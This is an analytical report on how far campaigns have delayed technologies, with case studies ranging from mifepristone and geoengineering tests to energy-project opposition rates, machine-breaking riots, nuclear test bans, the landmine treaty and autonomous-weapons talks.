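Mifepristone, or RU-486, blocks a hormone that sustains pregnancy, and doctors use it with a second drug to end early pregnancies. The French company Roussel-Uclaf developed it, and France approved it in September 1988. A month later, facing protests and boycott threats, the company stopped distributing it. Two days after that, the French health minister, Claude Évin, ordered it back on the market, calling the drug "the moral property of women." The state had leverage over Roussel because it owned more than a third of the company and could have licensed another manufacturer to make the drug.

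No American official could give such an order. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve only a drug that somebody submits, and Roussel didn't submit this one. American anti-abortion groups were threatening to boycott every product of Roussel and its German parent, Hoechst. Hoechst sold billions of dollars' worth of other goods in the United States each year, far more than the pill could earn. Hoechst's chairman also personally opposed abortion, so the boycott threat may have been only part of the reason Roussel didn't submit the pill.

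Import policy added a second barrier. In June 1989, after pressure from members of Congress, the FDA barred people from bringing the pill into the country for their own use. Leona Benten, a pregnant Californian, challenged the policy in July 1992 by flying in from London with a dose. Customs officers seized it, and the Supreme Court refused to order its return. The ban probably caused little delay by itself, since personal imports could never have supplied the whole country, but it showed Roussel what reception an application would get. President Clinton ordered a review of the ban two days after taking office in January 1993, and his officials began pressing Roussel to let someone else bring the drug to America.

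| Period | Length | What held the pill up |
|---|---|---|
| September 1988 to May 1994 | 5 years 8 months | Roussel wouldn't apply, then negotiated over the rights |
| May 1994 to March 1996 | 1 year 10 months | American trials and the application |
| March to September 1996 | 6 months | FDA review |
| September 1996 to September 2000 | 4 years | Search for a manufacturer and final conditions |

In May 1994 Roussel donated the American rights to the pill to the Population Council, a nonprofit research organization. The Council tested the pill on about 2,100 women, and the FDA judged it safe and effective in September 1996. But the Council had no factory, and large drug companies did not want to be involved. A Hungarian company, Gedeon Richter, agreed to make the pill but backed out in 1997. A lawsuit against the project's main investor, a lawyer who had hidden a forgery conviction, caused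 further delay. Danco Laboratories, a company set up to sell this one drug, found a manufacturer in Shanghai, and the FDA approved the pill in September 2000.

The trials and review that any new drug would have needed took two years and four months. That leaves at most nine years and eight months of delay from the campaign, and a little less after subtracting the investor's troubles. European approvals suggest a similar figure, since Britain approved the pill in July 1991 and Sweden in September 1992, eight to nine years before the United States. Roussel had picked those countries because abortion was legal and fairly uncontroversial there, so the gap probably overstates how much the anti-abortion movement delayed American approval. Roughly six to nine of the twelve years seems a fair estimate of the delay the campaign caused.

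The rest of Europe offers better evidence that the boycott mattered. Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and several other countries didn't get the pill until 1999, although their anti-abortion movements were mostly much weaker than the American one. Hoechst hadn't applied for approval there. In April 1997 it gave up its remaining rights to Édouard Sakiz, a former head of Roussel, whose new company sold nothing else, so a boycott couldn't hurt it. Within little more than two years, about ten European governments had approved the same drug. The threat to Hoechst's sales in America had also kept the pill from women in Germany, rather than displacing the technology to other countries.

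Canada's experience with mifepristone suggests that campaigns don't explain every long delay. Canada approved the drug only in 2015, 27 years after France, although its anti-abortion movement had far less power than the American one. For most of that time no company applied for approval, and a small market and a demanding regulator may have been enough to deter companies.

The halt in the United States ended when people who had no other business for a boycott to hurt took over the abortion pill. By 2023 pills accounted for nearly two thirds of abortions in the American health system. Opponents have since turned from boycotts to lawsuits and state bans, which can still restrict who gets the drug.

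### Two geoengineering tests that never happened

The British SPICE project planned to pump about 150 liters of water, roughly a bathtub's worth, up a kilometer-long hose held by a balloon. The water, which nobody thought was dangerous, was a stand-in for reflective particles. The open letter of September 2011 came from the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, and more than 50 other groups eventually signed it. They objected that working equipment would make the technology easier to deploy and would give governments an excuse to cut emissions more slowly.

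The organizers canceled the test in spring 2012. The lead scientist, Matthew Watson, cited the lack of agreed rules for such experiments and the patent conflict. Harrison notes that Jack Stilgoe, the project's historian, plays down public pressure and treats the decision as the team's own.

Harvard's SCoPEx project, first planned in 2017, would have released a small amount of mineral dust from a balloon and measured how it behaved. In early 2021, the Saami Council, Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Sweden's largest conservation group opposed a planned flight over Sweden, although it would not have released anything. The project's advisory committee put the flight on hold and said the team should first talk to people in Sweden, including the Saami. The Swedish company that was to launch the balloon also withdrew. Harvard ended SCoPEx in March 2024, and Frank Keutsch, who led the project,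 said he wanted to move on to other research.

SPICE's hose test is now 15 years late, SCoPEx's first flight is five and a half years late, and neither is likely to happen. Multiplying those delays by Harrison's estimates of the campaigners' effect, 30 to 60 percentage points for SCoPEx and 10 to 30 for SPICE, attributes about two to three years of SCoPEx's delay so far to campaigners, and one and a half to four and a half years of SPICE's. Nobody was ready to cool the planet in 2011 or 2021, so the campaigns delayed research into whether the idea would work.

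No law had forbidden either test. A 2010 decision under the UN's biodiversity treaty discouraged geoengineering, but it wasn't binding and exempted small scientific studies. The halt therefore depended on universities caring what critics thought, and people who cared less could still run their own tests. A British researcher working alone sent up balloons in 2021 and 2022 with less than $1,000 of equipment, and in 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released a few grams of sulfur over Mexico, which announced a ban in January 2023. Neither project was designed to learn much about the atmosphere.

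Better-funded groups have since entered the field. Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company, raised $60 million in October 2025, about 80 times what Harrison reports for Make Sunsets. It hoped to begin controlled outdoor tests in 2026 and had not disclosed what its particles were made of. Britain's public research agency ARIA announced a program of about £57 million in 2025 that included several small outdoor experiments. Some of this work would have happened without the halt at Harvard, but the halt has left private companies with a larger share of the field, and they are under less obligation to publish what they find.

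Local and state governments have started to impose firmer limits. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, unanimously refused to let University of Washington researchers continue spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier, although the city's consultants had found no measurable health risk. The researchers hadn't told the city before they began. That same year, Tennessee banned the release of substances to alter the weather or temperature. Florida made this a felony in 2025, punishable by up to five years in prison.

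Much of the support for the state laws came from people who believe that the white trails behind airliners are secret chemical spraying, a very different movement from the Saami Council and Greenpeace. The laws may do more to prevent experiments than the letters did. Harvard's committee could have changed its mind at its next meeting, but a scientist who wants to release a few grams of dust over Florida has to persuade the legislature to change the law, even if the campaign for it has ended.

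## How often local opposition cancels or delays energy projects

A single famous case can be misleading, as two American oil pipelines show. The company behind Keystone XL abandoned the project in 2021, after more than a decade of protests, lawsuits and contradictory decisions by three presidents. The Dakota Access pipeline drew thousands of protesters to camps in North Dakota in 2016, but it opened in June 2017, only about five months late. To know what usually happens, a forecaster needs a base rate, the share of all comparable projects that opponents delay or stop. There have been too few supersonic airliners to calculate one, but energy companies have proposed thousands of wind farms, solar farms, pipelines and power plants since 2000, and researchers have tried to tally the outcomes.

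### Counting disputes

The largest sample is global and comes from *Movements shaping climate futures* (2020), by Leah Temper and colleagues. They used the Environmental Justice Atlas, an online database of conflicts written up by activists and academics. They started with 2,909 conflicts, dropped the older ones and those that weren't about energy, and kept 649 (Temper, Avila and colleagues, *Protestas contra proyectos energéticos “marrones” y “verdes”*, 2021). Of these, 371 were over fossil fuels and 278 over low-carbon projects, mostly hydroelectric dams. About a quarter of the projects had stopped, at least temporarily. Many of the conflicts were severe, and a tenth involved killings of environmental activists, so that share may not apply to an ordinary zoning dispute over a solar farm in Indiana.

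Susskind, Chun and colleagues (2022), in *Sources of opposition to renewable energy projects in the United States*, found a higher failure rate. They studied 53 wind, solar and geothermal projects in 28 states that had been delayed or refused between 2008 and 2021. Developers permanently canceled 49 percent of them, 34 percent had significant delays and trouble getting permits, and 26 percent resumed after stopping for months or years. Some projects fit more than one of these categories. Because the researchers chose projects that were already in trouble, the 49 percent applies to stalled projects, and the cancellation rate for new proposals is much lower. The delays and cancellations affected almost 4,600 megawatts of capacity, less than 3 percent of the wind and solar capacity the country added in those years, though opponents probably held up other projects too.

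The longest American list of contested renewable energy projects comes from the Sabin Center at Columbia University, which also helps supporters of such projects find free lawyers. Webb and Norman (2026), in *Opposition to Renewable Energy Facilities in the United States*, count 567 projects that had met significant local opposition by the end of 2025. About 40 percent of these have failed, though perhaps not only because of the opposition, according to the Sabin Center's *Widespread Local Opposition, Often Driven by Misinformation, Continues to Hamper Renewable Energy*. The 2025 edition of the list had 498 projects and the 2024 edition had 378. This growth is only weak evidence that opposition is increasing, because most projects stay on the list after the dispute ends. The total would therefore rise even if new disputes were becoming rarer.

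### Counting every project

To measure how often disputes start, researchers have to include projects that nobody opposed. In *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America*, Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues (2023) studied 1,184 American and 231 Canadian wind projects from 2000 to 2016. They collected almost 36,000 news articles and had students look for protests, lawsuits, attempts to pass restrictive laws, and hostile letters to the editor. A project counted as opposed if at least three articles described such actions. By that standard, 17 percent of the American projects and 18 percent of the Canadian ones met opposition. The American rate rose from 13 percent in 2000–2008 to 19 percent in 2009–2016, and the Canadian rate from 8 to 21 percent.

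The protests were usually small. Where articles gave the number of protesters, the median was 23 in the United States and 34 in Canada. Some of these groups barely qualify as organized campaigns, but a small group can still file a lawsuit, and opponents took 68 percent of the contested American projects to court.

The 17 percent is probably too low. Stokes and colleagues relied mainly on a federal form that developers tend to file only once they have a signed contract, so projects that failed early are often missing. When they checked their data against an early Sabin Center list, they found 25 more opposed projects, all but one of which had failed. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as opposition. Stokes and colleagues cite a study of 53 proposed wind farms in the western United States, where 36 percent met some kind of public opposition but only 8 percent saw a protest.

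For *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012), Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet studied 20 American communities where a company had proposed a large energy project that needed a full federal environmental review. They chose communities whether or not anyone had protested, to avoid selecting only famous disputes. Opposition was very low overall, and most of the communities never mobilized, even though the projects were risky enough that a movement might have been expected. In *Movement Emergence and Success*, McAdam uses the study to caution would-be organizers that sustained movements are exceedingly rare. Twenty communities are too few for an exact rate, but the result is evidence against the idea that a hazardous project usually sets off a campaign.

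Lawsuits against energy projects are more common than movements against them. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, found that opponents had sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects it examined, all of which had completed the most detailed kind of federal review. This is consistent with McAdam and Boudet, because a national organization can sue over a project that the project's neighbors have ignored. The sample is also unusual, since only projects that use federal land or money normally need such a review. The same researchers argue in Resources magazine's *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* that other obstacles may delay wind and solar power more than reviews and lawsuits do.

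### Who gives the permit

Most American wind and solar farms are on private land and need a permit from a state or local authority. Researchers from Berkeley Lab and the University of Massachusetts Amherst followed 460 projects that applied to state authorities in 19 states, mostly between 2015 and 2024. Of the 365 that had reached an outcome, 90 percent got their permit, mostly within about a year, according to pv magazine's *Most state-permitted U.S. solar and wind projects in 19 states* (2026). The other 10 percent includes refusals and projects that developers withdrew for any reason, so opponents stopped at most a tenth of these 365 projects at this stage.

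Local opposition may have stopped other projects before their developers applied for permits. Juniper Katz, one of the researchers, suggests in UMass Amherst's *Most US Wind and Solar Projects Win Permits Within About a Year* that some developers satisfy local demands before they apply. Developers who can't may never apply, and their projects would be missing from the 460.

Opponents in Ohio became much more effective when the authorities gave their objections more weight. Until 2021, the state's siting board had approved every wind and solar project it considered. That year a new law let counties put areas off limits to large renewable projects. Projects already under way were supposed to be exempt, but the board began deferring to local officials on those too. Of the 61 Ohio projects in the whole study, the board rejected seven and developers withdrew five. Inside Climate News' *Ohio Is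 Where Wind and Solar Projects Go to Die* reports that a project had almost no chance if local officials opposed it unanimously. Opponents could now stop a project by winning over a few elected officials at township meetings, without having to convince the state board that it was harmful.

Local authorities may refuse more projects than states do, but the evidence is limited. *Permitting and siting of wind and solar in Massachusetts* (2026) has complete data for only 26 projects in the state, where towns issue most permits. Sixteen had received permits, and the other ten had failed or were in court. Decisions took 250 days on average, and longer for the projects that failed. In Virginia, authorities now refuse more solar permits than they approve, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects.

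### How long the delays last

Local opposition also delays projects that it doesn't cancel. To measure these delays, Berkeley Lab surveyed wind and solar developers in spring 2023 (Nilson, Hoen and Rand, 2024, *Survey of Utility-Scale Wind and Solar Developers Report*). It invited 713 people and got usable answers from 123, whose employers had built about half of the country's recent wind and solar capacity. When opposition delayed a project, the delay averaged about 11 months for solar and 14 for wind. Large projects usually take four to six years from the first local contact to operation, so such a delay adds roughly a fifth to that time.

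The developers also reported that at least 30 percent of their companies' siting applications over the previous five years had been canceled. They blamed community opposition more than any other cause for their most recent canceled project, followed by supply problems and trouble connecting to the grid. Of those projects, 58 percent had more than one main cause.

These answers may well overstate the effect of opposition. About two thirds of the respondents worked directly on community relations, so they saw more of the neighbors' objections than of the company's finances. Less than a fifth of those eligible answered the survey, and people who had been through a bitter local dispute may have been the most eager to respond. Respondents may also have blamed opponents for ending projects that were failing anyway.

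But the survey could understate opponents' effect, because it lists restrictive local rules as a separate cause, and opponents often demanded those rules. *Halfway up the ladder* (Nilson, Rand and colleagues, 2024) quotes a developer who consulted a community openly for about three years before applying for a permit. Opponents used the time to recall supportive local officials and get new limits on solar farms passed.

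### Why failure rates range from 10 to 73 percent

The highest rate is for fossil-fuel export projects. The Sightline Institute, a nonprofit, listed 55 that companies had proposed on the coasts of Oregon, Washington and British Columbia over ten years. Forty had failed, or 73 percent, and six were complete, according to Grist's *A decade of wins against fossil fuel projects*. The list starts from all the proposals, so the high rate doesn't come from omitting projects that drew little opposition. But changing energy prices and regulation helped stop these projects, along with activism. Companies also compete to serve the same foreign buyers, so many export terminals would have failed without any protest.

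The other differences come mostly from what each study counts. Samples of disputes leave out projects that nobody opposed, so Susskind and colleagues' 49 percent and the Sabin Center's 40 percent can't be applied to new proposals. The state permit study has the opposite problem, because it begins after many weak or unpopular projects have dropped out. The developers' 30 percent is in between. It includes projects that needed only local permits, and projects that lost their grid connection or never found a buyer for their electricity.

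None of these rates accounts for canceled projects that were replaced by others or would have failed anyway. In the Berkeley Lab survey, companies had sold or transferred only 6 percent of canceled projects, so another firm rarely took over the site, but the original developer or a competitor could have built elsewhere. Replacement is easier to see with oil. Canada's exports to the United States kept growing after Keystone XL failed, because other pipelines carried the oil.

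### A worked example

Suppose developers plan 100 wind farms of 100 megawatts each, all designed to run for 30 years. One in five meets opposition, about the American rate that Stokes and colleagues found for 2009–2016. Of the contested projects, 40 percent fail, as on the Sabin Center's list, and the rest open 14 months late, the average for wind in the developer survey. Then:

share of projects contested and canceled = 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 percent

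average delay across the 100 projects = 0.2 × 0.6 × 14 = 1.7 months

Cancellations account for nearly all of the loss. The eight cancelled wind farms would have supplied 800 megawatts for 30 years, or 24,000 megawatt-years. The 12 delayed farms lose only 1,400 megawatt-years, because they still run for their full 30 years once they open.

But some of the eight would have failed anyway. If 30 percent of all projects fail, as the developers reported, and 40 percent of contested ones do, then 27.5 percent of uncontested ones must fail. If the contested projects would otherwise have failed at that rate too, opposition raised their chance of failure by 12.5 percentage points and so blocked 2.5 percent of the planned capacity (0.2 × 12.5), not 8 percent.

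| What counts as a loss | Capacity never built | Share of planned output lost |
|---|---|---|
| All contested projects that failed | 800 MW | 8.5% |
| Only failures beyond the usual rate | 250 MW | 3.0% |
| The same, if developers replace half of that capacity elsewhere after five years | 125 MW | 1.9% |

All three rows include the output lost to late openings.

The second and third rows are closer to the loss attributable to opposition, but they are sensitive to inputs that come from different samples. If half of the contested projects failed instead of 40 percent, the capacity lost to opposition would double to 5 percent. That is plausible, because some of the disputes on the Sabin Center's list are unresolved and more of those projects may fail. Contested wind farms are also larger than others, averaging 110 megawatts against 70 in the American data, so a count of projects understates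 the capacity at stake. But large projects might fail more often even without opposition.

### Projects that nobody proposes

The example also leaves out wind farms that developers decided not to plan. In the Berkeley Lab survey, 61 percent of solar developers agreed that they were unlikely to attempt a project where they expected substantial opposition. Open Road Renewables, a Texas company, told Inside Climate News that it would plan no more projects in Ohio after the siting board rejected one and the company withdrew another. A count of Ohio cancellations won't include the projects it would otherwise have planned there, though some may be built in other states.

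Local rules also deter developers. Webb and Norman count at least 888 state and local restrictions on renewable projects by the end of 2025. The World Resources Institute's *Clean Energy's Growing Problem* cites a projection that local laws in six Great Lakes states could reduce large-scale solar development there by 18 percent, or about 8,000 megawatts, by 2040. That is more than twice the share lost in the first row of the table, though it is only a forecast, and a county board can restrict solar farms without a campaign asking it to. Even so, campaigns may prevent more capacity by getting rules passed than by defeating individual projects.

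## Do campaigns work when governments want the technology?

A government can lose a wind farm or a pipeline without becoming noticeably weaker than its rivals. But opponents of textile machinery and nuclear weapons faced governments that thought their wealth or survival was at stake. If Dafoe is right that competition between states weeds out those that refuse powerful technologies, these campaigns should nearly always have failed. Several partly succeeded, and those successes have much in common.

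### Machine-breaking in England

In 1811 textile workers known as Luddites began smashing the frames that knitted stockings in the English Midlands, and others in Yorkshire and Lancashire soon attacked other machines. The Midlands Luddites destroyed about 1,000 of some 25,000 frames in their first year, according to *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005). Although Britain was at war with Napoleon, it used 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, more than Wellington had at the start of the campaign in Spain and Portugal in 1808. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and more than 30 Luddites were hanged in 1812 and 1813.

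Many of the Luddites weren't trying to delay a technology. Griffin explains in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that most of the early Midlands attacks were meant to force concessions from employers on wages and other matters. The workers won higher wages for a while. Earlier attacks on machines that were new caused longer delays. After riots in Wiltshire between 1799 and 1802, clothmakers there didn't bring back the gig mill, which finished woolen cloth, until after 1815. But the region was losing business to Yorkshire anyway, so the country as a whole lost little.

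The Swing riots of 1830 had a larger effect. Their main target was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had supplied up to half of a farm laborer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of five. From August 1830, laborers across southern and eastern England smashed these machines, set fire to barns and sent threatening letters signed "Swing." In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) counted more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

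Caprettini and Voth also tested whether the machines caused the unrest. The chance of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with threshing machines and 13.6 percent in the others. The machines might have spread mainly in parishes that were already prone to unrest, so they compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had been no more violent than others before 1830, but they had more machines and then more riots. From this comparison, they estimated that each extra machine led to more than six riots. That estimate is probably too high, because the data come from advertisements and farm surveys that missed most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had an advertisement for one.

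This is good evidence that the machines caused riots, but it doesn't show whether the riots delayed the machines. Local authorities were lenient at first. A Kent court gave the first machine-breakers four days in jail, partly because it feared reprisals, and laborers elsewhere took the light sentence as approval. The national government was much harsher. In December 1830 the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, told magistrates to stop advising farmers to give up their machines, because the law protected machines like any other property. The army put down the riots, and courts sentenced about 250 people to death. Griffin cites a count of 19 people executed and 505 transported to Australia.

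Despite the government's violence, threshing machines weren't in general use again in many districts until the early 1840s, which Griffin considers arguably the rioters' greatest success. Soldiers could disperse a crowd but couldn't guard every barn at night. Farmers also had little reason to take the risk, because labor was cheap and they paid local taxes to support unemployed men. The radical journalist William Cobbett wrote in 1831 that the machines were "by no means a profitable concern." The riots and thin profits together plausibly caused a delay of about ten years. The government had less at stake than its violence suggests, since laborers could thresh the same grain by hand.

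### Why French machine-breaking had more effect

French workers broke machines less often than English workers, but Horn argues they delayed industry more. In the summer and fall of 1789, as the Revolution began, crowds around Rouen destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies, which spun several threads at once. In Troyes a crowd killed the mayor, whom posters had accused of favoring machines. The city banned mechanized spinning the next day, although this put at least 800 people out of work. Manufacturers there didn't invest much in machinery again until Napoleon took power ten years later.

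The French state wanted the machines, and before 1789 it spent years attracting English mechanics and paying for copies of their equipment. After 1789 it couldn't protect anyone who installed machines, and manufacturers feared that the next riot would become another revolution. In England, the inventor James Hargreaves moved to Nottingham after mobs destroyed his spinning jennies, and set up again there, in a town known for industrial violence. Jacques Sauvade, who made forks by machine in Saint-Étienne, moved to a quieter region after a crowd burned his workshop in 1789, and Saint-Étienne lost the industry.

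The comparison suggests that a government's ability to protect a technology matters as much as wanting it. Kitschelt makes a similar argument about antinuclear protest. The size of the French delay is less certain. France was about a generation behind Britain in industrial technology by 1815, but Horn also lists war, smuggling and shortages of raw materials and skilled workers among the causes. Other historians have denied that workers' hostility was a serious obstacle. A delay of ten years in the worst-hit towns is better supported than one of 25 years for the whole country.

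### The ban on nuclear tests above ground

Campaigns against nuclear weapons faced much stronger states, each of which believed falling behind the other could be fatal. The movement against testing grew after an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in March 1954 dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat and one of the crew died. More than 30 million Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s, new groups in Britain and the United States marched against the tests. By 1961, scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in American children's baby teeth.

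The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. In August 1963 the three signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They had strategic reasons to sign. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought them close to war, and the American government hoped that a ban would make it harder for China and others to develop a bomb.

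The signatories also gave up little under the treaty, because their scientists had learned to test underground. Campaigners had wanted to end all testing, but the Americans demanded more inspections on Soviet territory than Moscow would accept. About two thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty. The world's stockpile grew from more than 30,000 warheads in 1963 to about 70,000 in 1986.

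Diplomacy explains fairly well why the United States and the Soviet Union wanted some agreement in 1963. Public pressure better explains why they banned atmospheric tests, which had put radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Campaigners also helped get the treaty ratified. Letters to Congress heavily opposed a test ban when Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and a founder of the main American antinuclear group, organized a public campaign for it. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

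France and China, which had less experience with nuclear weapons, refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, when it moved its tests underground after years of protests in the Pacific and lawsuits by Australia and New Zealand. China continued atmospheric testing until 1980.

### Closing the test site in Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union carried out most of its nuclear tests near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, then a Soviet republic. In February 1989, after two underground tests there leaked radioactive gas, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov used a television appearance to call for a public meeting. The resulting movement named itself Nevada-Semipalatinsk, to include opponents of the main American test site. The authorities canceled 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year, which Harrison credits to the protests. The last explosion at the site was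 in October 1989, and Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site in August 1991.

The movement worked in unusually good conditions. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had begun to tolerate protest and had already halted Soviet testing for 18 months from 1985. Kazakh officials wanted more independence from Moscow, and the test site was a popular grievance. The armed forces could also move their tests to the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, but they carried out only one there, in October 1990, before Gorbachev declared another moratorium a year later.

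Without the movement, testing at Semipalatinsk would probably have continued until the October 1991 moratorium, so campaigners ended it about two years early. That was a real gain for people living nearby, after 40 years of explosions. It made little difference to the balance of power, because the Soviet Union kept its arsenal and the Cold War was ending.

Harrison estimates that protest added only 5 to 15 percentage points to the chance that Kazakhstan would give up its nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,400 long-range warheads were on Kazakh territory, though Moscow controlled their launch. In 1992 Nazarbayev suggested keeping nuclear weapons temporarily, partly out of fear of Russia. The United States then paid for much of the removal and supplied technical help, and the last warheads left in 1995.

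### Sweden's abandoned bomb

Sweden began working toward a nuclear weapon in the 1940s and was technically able to build one by the late 1950s, when most Swedes and many leading politicians supported doing so. Opponents formed the Action Group against Swedish Nuclear Bombs, and the women's organization of the ruling Social Democrats also objected. To avoid splitting the party, the government put off a decision while research continued. Opinion turned against the bomb in the 1960s, and Sweden formally gave it up in 1968.

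Sweden's leaders also had strategic reasons not to build nuclear weapons. A small arsenal might not have deterred the Soviet Union and could have drawn Sweden into a nuclear war. It would also have taken money from the welfare state and the regular armed forces. Sweden was officially neutral but had some reason to expect American help if the Soviet Union attacked.

Harrison puts the protesters' effect at 1 to 15 percentage points. Over the 58 years since 1968, that implies an expected delay of seven months to almost nine years. The range is too wide to base a forecast on, but the upper end isn't absurd. The campaign helped make postponement the easiest choice for a divided party, and by the time the government had to decide, it had fewer reasons to want the bomb.

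### The nuclear freeze

In the early 1980s American campaigners called for a nuclear freeze, in which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and voters in nine states passed referendums for a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983. Later that month it voted to keep funding the MX, a new long-range missile.

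Harrison estimates that the movement raised the chance of President Reagan's turn toward arms control by 20 to 40 percentage points. Part of Harrison's evidence is the claim that Reagan went from calling the protesters dupes of the Soviets to telling them "I'm with you," but Reagan made the friendly remark in April 1982 and the accusation that October. A private comment from 1983 is better evidence. Reagan told the secretary of state that if arms control remained a political issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons.

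The link to actual reductions is weaker, and Harrison gives the movement only 5 to 15 points for the treaties that followed. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all of their nearly 2,700 land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Gorbachev, who took office in 1985, wanted to cut military spending. Moscow also wanted the removal of the new missiles that the United States had begun placing in Western Europe in late 1983, despite enormous protests there. The world's nuclear stockpile has since fallen by more than 80 percent, but most of that reduction came after the Cold War ended, when the mass protests were over.

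Opponents did better against plans that would have affected their own land. The Carter administration planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah, so that Soviet planners wouldn't know where to aim. Ranchers and environmental groups objected, and in May 1981 the Mormon Church joined them. Reagan, who also doubted that the plan would work, dropped it that October. The opponents kept the missiles out of the desert and helped reduce their number, but the Air Force eventually put 50 of them in existing silos in Wyoming.

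### The landmine treaty

Landmines are a better case for campaigners, because armies all over the world were using them. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six organizations founded in 1992, publicized how mines maimed farmers and children long after wars had ended. Governments first discussed the problem under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 1996 the members agreed only to restrict the use of mines.

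Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then bypassed the CCW. He invited any willing government to come to Ottawa by the end of 1997 and sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, the kind a footstep sets off. That December, 122 countries signed, and membership later passed 160. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The campaign deserves a large share of the credit, since the usual forum had just failed and no major military power was pushing for a ban.

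The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. American negotiators wanted an exception for the mines that protect South Korea, and the other governments refused. The treaty may have influenced the United States anyway. American forces are known to have used antipersonnel mines only once between 1991 and 2024, in Afghanistan in 2002. Avoiding them was easy, though, because the United States fought its wars far from home and controlled the air. In November 2024 President Biden agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, where Russia had laid them in huge numbers.

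Members have also begun to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, and each withdrawal took effect six months later. All five border Russia and said they needed mines to deter an invasion. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for this. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay.

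The five countries that left the treaty had stayed in it only while they felt fairly safe. Finland and Poland were hesitant from the start and didn't join until 2012. Membership still has an effect after withdrawal, because Finland destroyed about a million mines and can't replace them at once. But forecasters should treat a ban of this kind as a delay whose length depends on how dangerous its members think their neighbors are.

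### Autonomous weapons

Some of the people behind the landmine ban helped start the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. The campaign calls for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. It did not cause the American military's policy requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over such weapons, which was issued earlier, in November 2012. Governments began discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014.

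Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a binding rule. In November 2026 the CCW held a review conference in Geneva, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to move toward a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). More than 100 countries wanted a new law. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others led a push to negotiate one within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

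Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations, and the 128 members agreed to keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). They left open whether any future rules will be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including Russia and the United States.

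Armies are already using autonomous weapons while diplomats discuss them. Deen describes a growing use of these weapons, especially drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars. In *Killer robots*, Foulkes (2026) reports that humanitarian groups warned in Geneva that military AI was advancing far faster than the talks. The campaign may have discouraged some undisclosed projects, but there is no good evidence that it has measurably delayed these weapons.

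The consensus rule explains why the talks failed, but not why Russia and the United States objected. In 1995 the same forum banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined the ban. Armies had little need for those lasers, but they have a strong need for drones that can find a target after the enemy jams the operator's radio link.

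Campaigners could copy the landmine strategy and seek a treaty outside the CCW. They would have plenty of support, since 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Such a treaty might stigmatize the weapons and restrain the countries that signed, but it couldn't bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

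### What governments were willing to give up

Campaigners won the most from governments that had another way to get what they wanted. Nuclear powers could test underground, the Air Force could put its missiles in Wyoming, and English farmers could thresh by hand. In most of these cases, the concession also removed a harm that people could see or measure near their homes, such as fallout, lost winter wages or missiles on ranchland. Campaigners could recruit the people who suffered that harm, and officials could end it without giving up the technology.

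Countries gave up a whole class of weapons mainly when they expected to lose little by it. Sweden doubted that a few nuclear bombs would protect it, and most members of the landmine treaty didn't expect an invasion. This supports Harrison's conclusion that geopolitical incentives don't always decide what countries do, but only for countries that aren't in a close race. Harrison also looked for cases in which protest might have mattered, so the list leaves out many failures. For example, Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament has demanded since 1958 that Britain give up its nuclear weapons even if other countries keep theirs. The Labour Party adopted a similar policy, lost the 1983 election badly and later dropped the policy, and Britain still has nuclear weapons.

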